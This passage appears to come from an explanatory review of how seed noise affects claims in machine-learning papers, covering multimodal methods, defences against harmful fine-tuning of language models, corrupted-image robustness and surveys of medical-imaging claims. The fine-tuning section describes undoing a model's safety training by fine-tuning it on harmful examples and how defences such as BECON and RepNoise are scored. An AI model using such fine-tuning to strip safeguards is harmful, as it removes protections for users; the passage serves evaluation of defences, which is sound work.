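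Some of the gains Dong and colleagues report are larger than the "marginal improvements" they describe. On recordings of faulty motors, MOOSA averaged 78.2% and plain training 69.9%. On kitchen videos with sound, MBCD led plain training by 5.1 points. They give no standard deviations for these averages, but with three runs each and a σ of 1.5 points, a gain of 5.1 points would be about four standard errors.

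The kitchen result didn't hold with a different type of network, however. When Dong and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks that process video and sound with transformers, MBCD's lead over plain training fell from 5.1 points to 0.7, which is well within seed noise. On the data set with humans, animals and cartoons, MOOSA fell below plain training. Running more seeds with the original networks would have made the 5.1-point gain look more certain, but it wouldn't have shown that the gain depended on those networks.

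### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

Anyone who can download a language model can fine-tune it on harmful examples and undo its safety training. Some developers try to prevent this by training the model to resist such fine-tuning before they release it. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) propose one such defence, BECON, in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* and compare it with an earlier one, RepNoise. They fine-tune the defended models on harmful examples, then ask them 699 malicious questions. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a moderation model flags, so lower is better.

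The main comparison used one seed. RepNoise did better in four of the attack settings, and Nguyen and colleagues reran two of those settings with two more seeds.

| Attack setting | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 14.8 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 |
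| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 0.8 |

In both settings, RepNoise won with the first seed and lost with the other two. When one method has a σ of 20 points, two single runs have to differ by about 39 points before seed noise becomes an unlikely explanation. RepNoise's lead with the first seed in the second setting was almost 25 points, which is below that threshold, though most readers would take it as decisive.

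The rerun doesn't establish the opposite order either. With three seeds, BECON's advantage in the first setting is 6.8 points with a standard error of 8.6, and in the second setting the means differ by less than a point. The difference in consistency is better supported. If the scores are normally distributed, the variance ratio gives p = 0.02 in the first setting and p = 0.003 in the second. Test-set noise can't explain RepNoise's spread, because with 699 questions its σ is at most 1.9 points. A developer who will release one model may care more about consistency than about the means, since RepNoise's worst score was 46 and BECON's was 34.

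After seeing their results, Nguyen and colleagues reran the two settings where their method, BECON, had lost by the most. An unusually large loss is partly due to chance, so it will tend to shrink in a rerun even if nothing is wrong with the competing method. The same applies to unusually large wins, but they didn't rerun any of BECON's wins. At 5 and 10 epochs, for example, BECON beat RepNoise by 12 and 13 points on one seed each. These leads would be within seed noise if RepNoise varied as much there as it did at 20 epochs, though it may vary less under weaker attacks.

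### Corrupted images

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a robustness gain that held under all eight seeds tested. Early in training, the method finds the filters in a network's first stage whose output changes least when an image is corrupted, keeps them, and replaces the others with flipped or rearranged copies of those it kept. On a ResNet-18, its average accuracies over 15 types of corruption were 34.2, 35.1, 34.9, 35.3, 35.4, 35.0, 35.8 and 37.6%, compared with 32.9% for the baseline.

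They conclude that the gain isn't due to a favourable seed. For the new method, that is right, but the baseline has only one score, which may come from an unlucky run. If the two methods were identical, one particular run out of nine would still be the lowest 11% of the time. The t-test gives stronger evidence because it uses the size of the gap. The eight scores have a mean of 35.4 and a standard deviation of 1.0. If the baseline has the same σ, the gain of 2.5 points has a standard error of

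1.0 × √(1/8 + 1) = 1.06.

The gain is 2.38 standard errors, just above the cut-off of 2.36 for seven degrees of freedom. More runs of the new method would hardly help, because the single baseline run contributes eight ninths of the variance of the difference. A second baseline run would lower the standard error to 0.79. Eight baseline runs would lower it to 0.5, and the same gain would then be five standard errors.

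The eight runs give clearer evidence of a drop in accuracy on ordinary images. That accuracy fell from 69.2% to an average of 68.35%, with a σ of only 0.14 points. By the same calculation, this smaller change is almost six standard errors.

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence for the gain by comparing many networks. The method lowered the average error on corrupted images in all 28 of their ImageNet comparisons, which cover different architectures and training recipes. If the method had no effect, each comparison would be about as likely to go either way, and 28 improvements out of 28 would be practically impossible, so seed noise is not a plausible explanation. A systematic difference in how the baselines and the new models were trained could still produce this pattern.

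Single runs provide weaker evidence for the individual choices within the method. In one experiment, adding only the selection step raised accuracy on corrupted images from 32.9% to 33.5%. In another, the chosen way of rearranging filters scored 35.6% and two alternatives scored 35.5%. With a σ of 1.0, two single runs have to differ by 2.8 points to be distinguished, so these results don't show which parts of the method matter, even if readers can trust that the whole method has an effect.

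### Performance claims in general

Two larger surveys cover ordinary performance rather than robustness. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou et al., 2025) examined papers that introduce new methods for analysing medical images. More than 80% of these papers claimed that their method outperformed existing ones. The survey used the published scores and an estimate of how similarly competing models behave to calculate the probability that each claimed ranking arose by chance. That probability exceeded 5% in 86% of papers on classification and 53% of papers on segmentation (outlining structures such as tumours).

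These percentages count the papers without enough evidence to keep the risk of a false claim below the usual 5%, whether their risk is 6% or 50%. Many of the methods may really be better, so the figures don't mean that 86% of the classification claims are false. We also can't apply the figures to robustness, where σ is often larger but so are some of the gains.

In a 2021 study of benchmark variance, Bouthillier and colleagues similarly plotted published results by year on CIFAR-10 and a text sentiment task against the noise they had measured on each benchmark. Some but not all new records beat the previous best by more than noise would explain. Bouthillier and colleagues estimated that a typical published improvement was about 2σ. If both scores come from single runs, that improvement is 1.4 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.16. With five runs of each method, it would be 3.2 standard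 errors.
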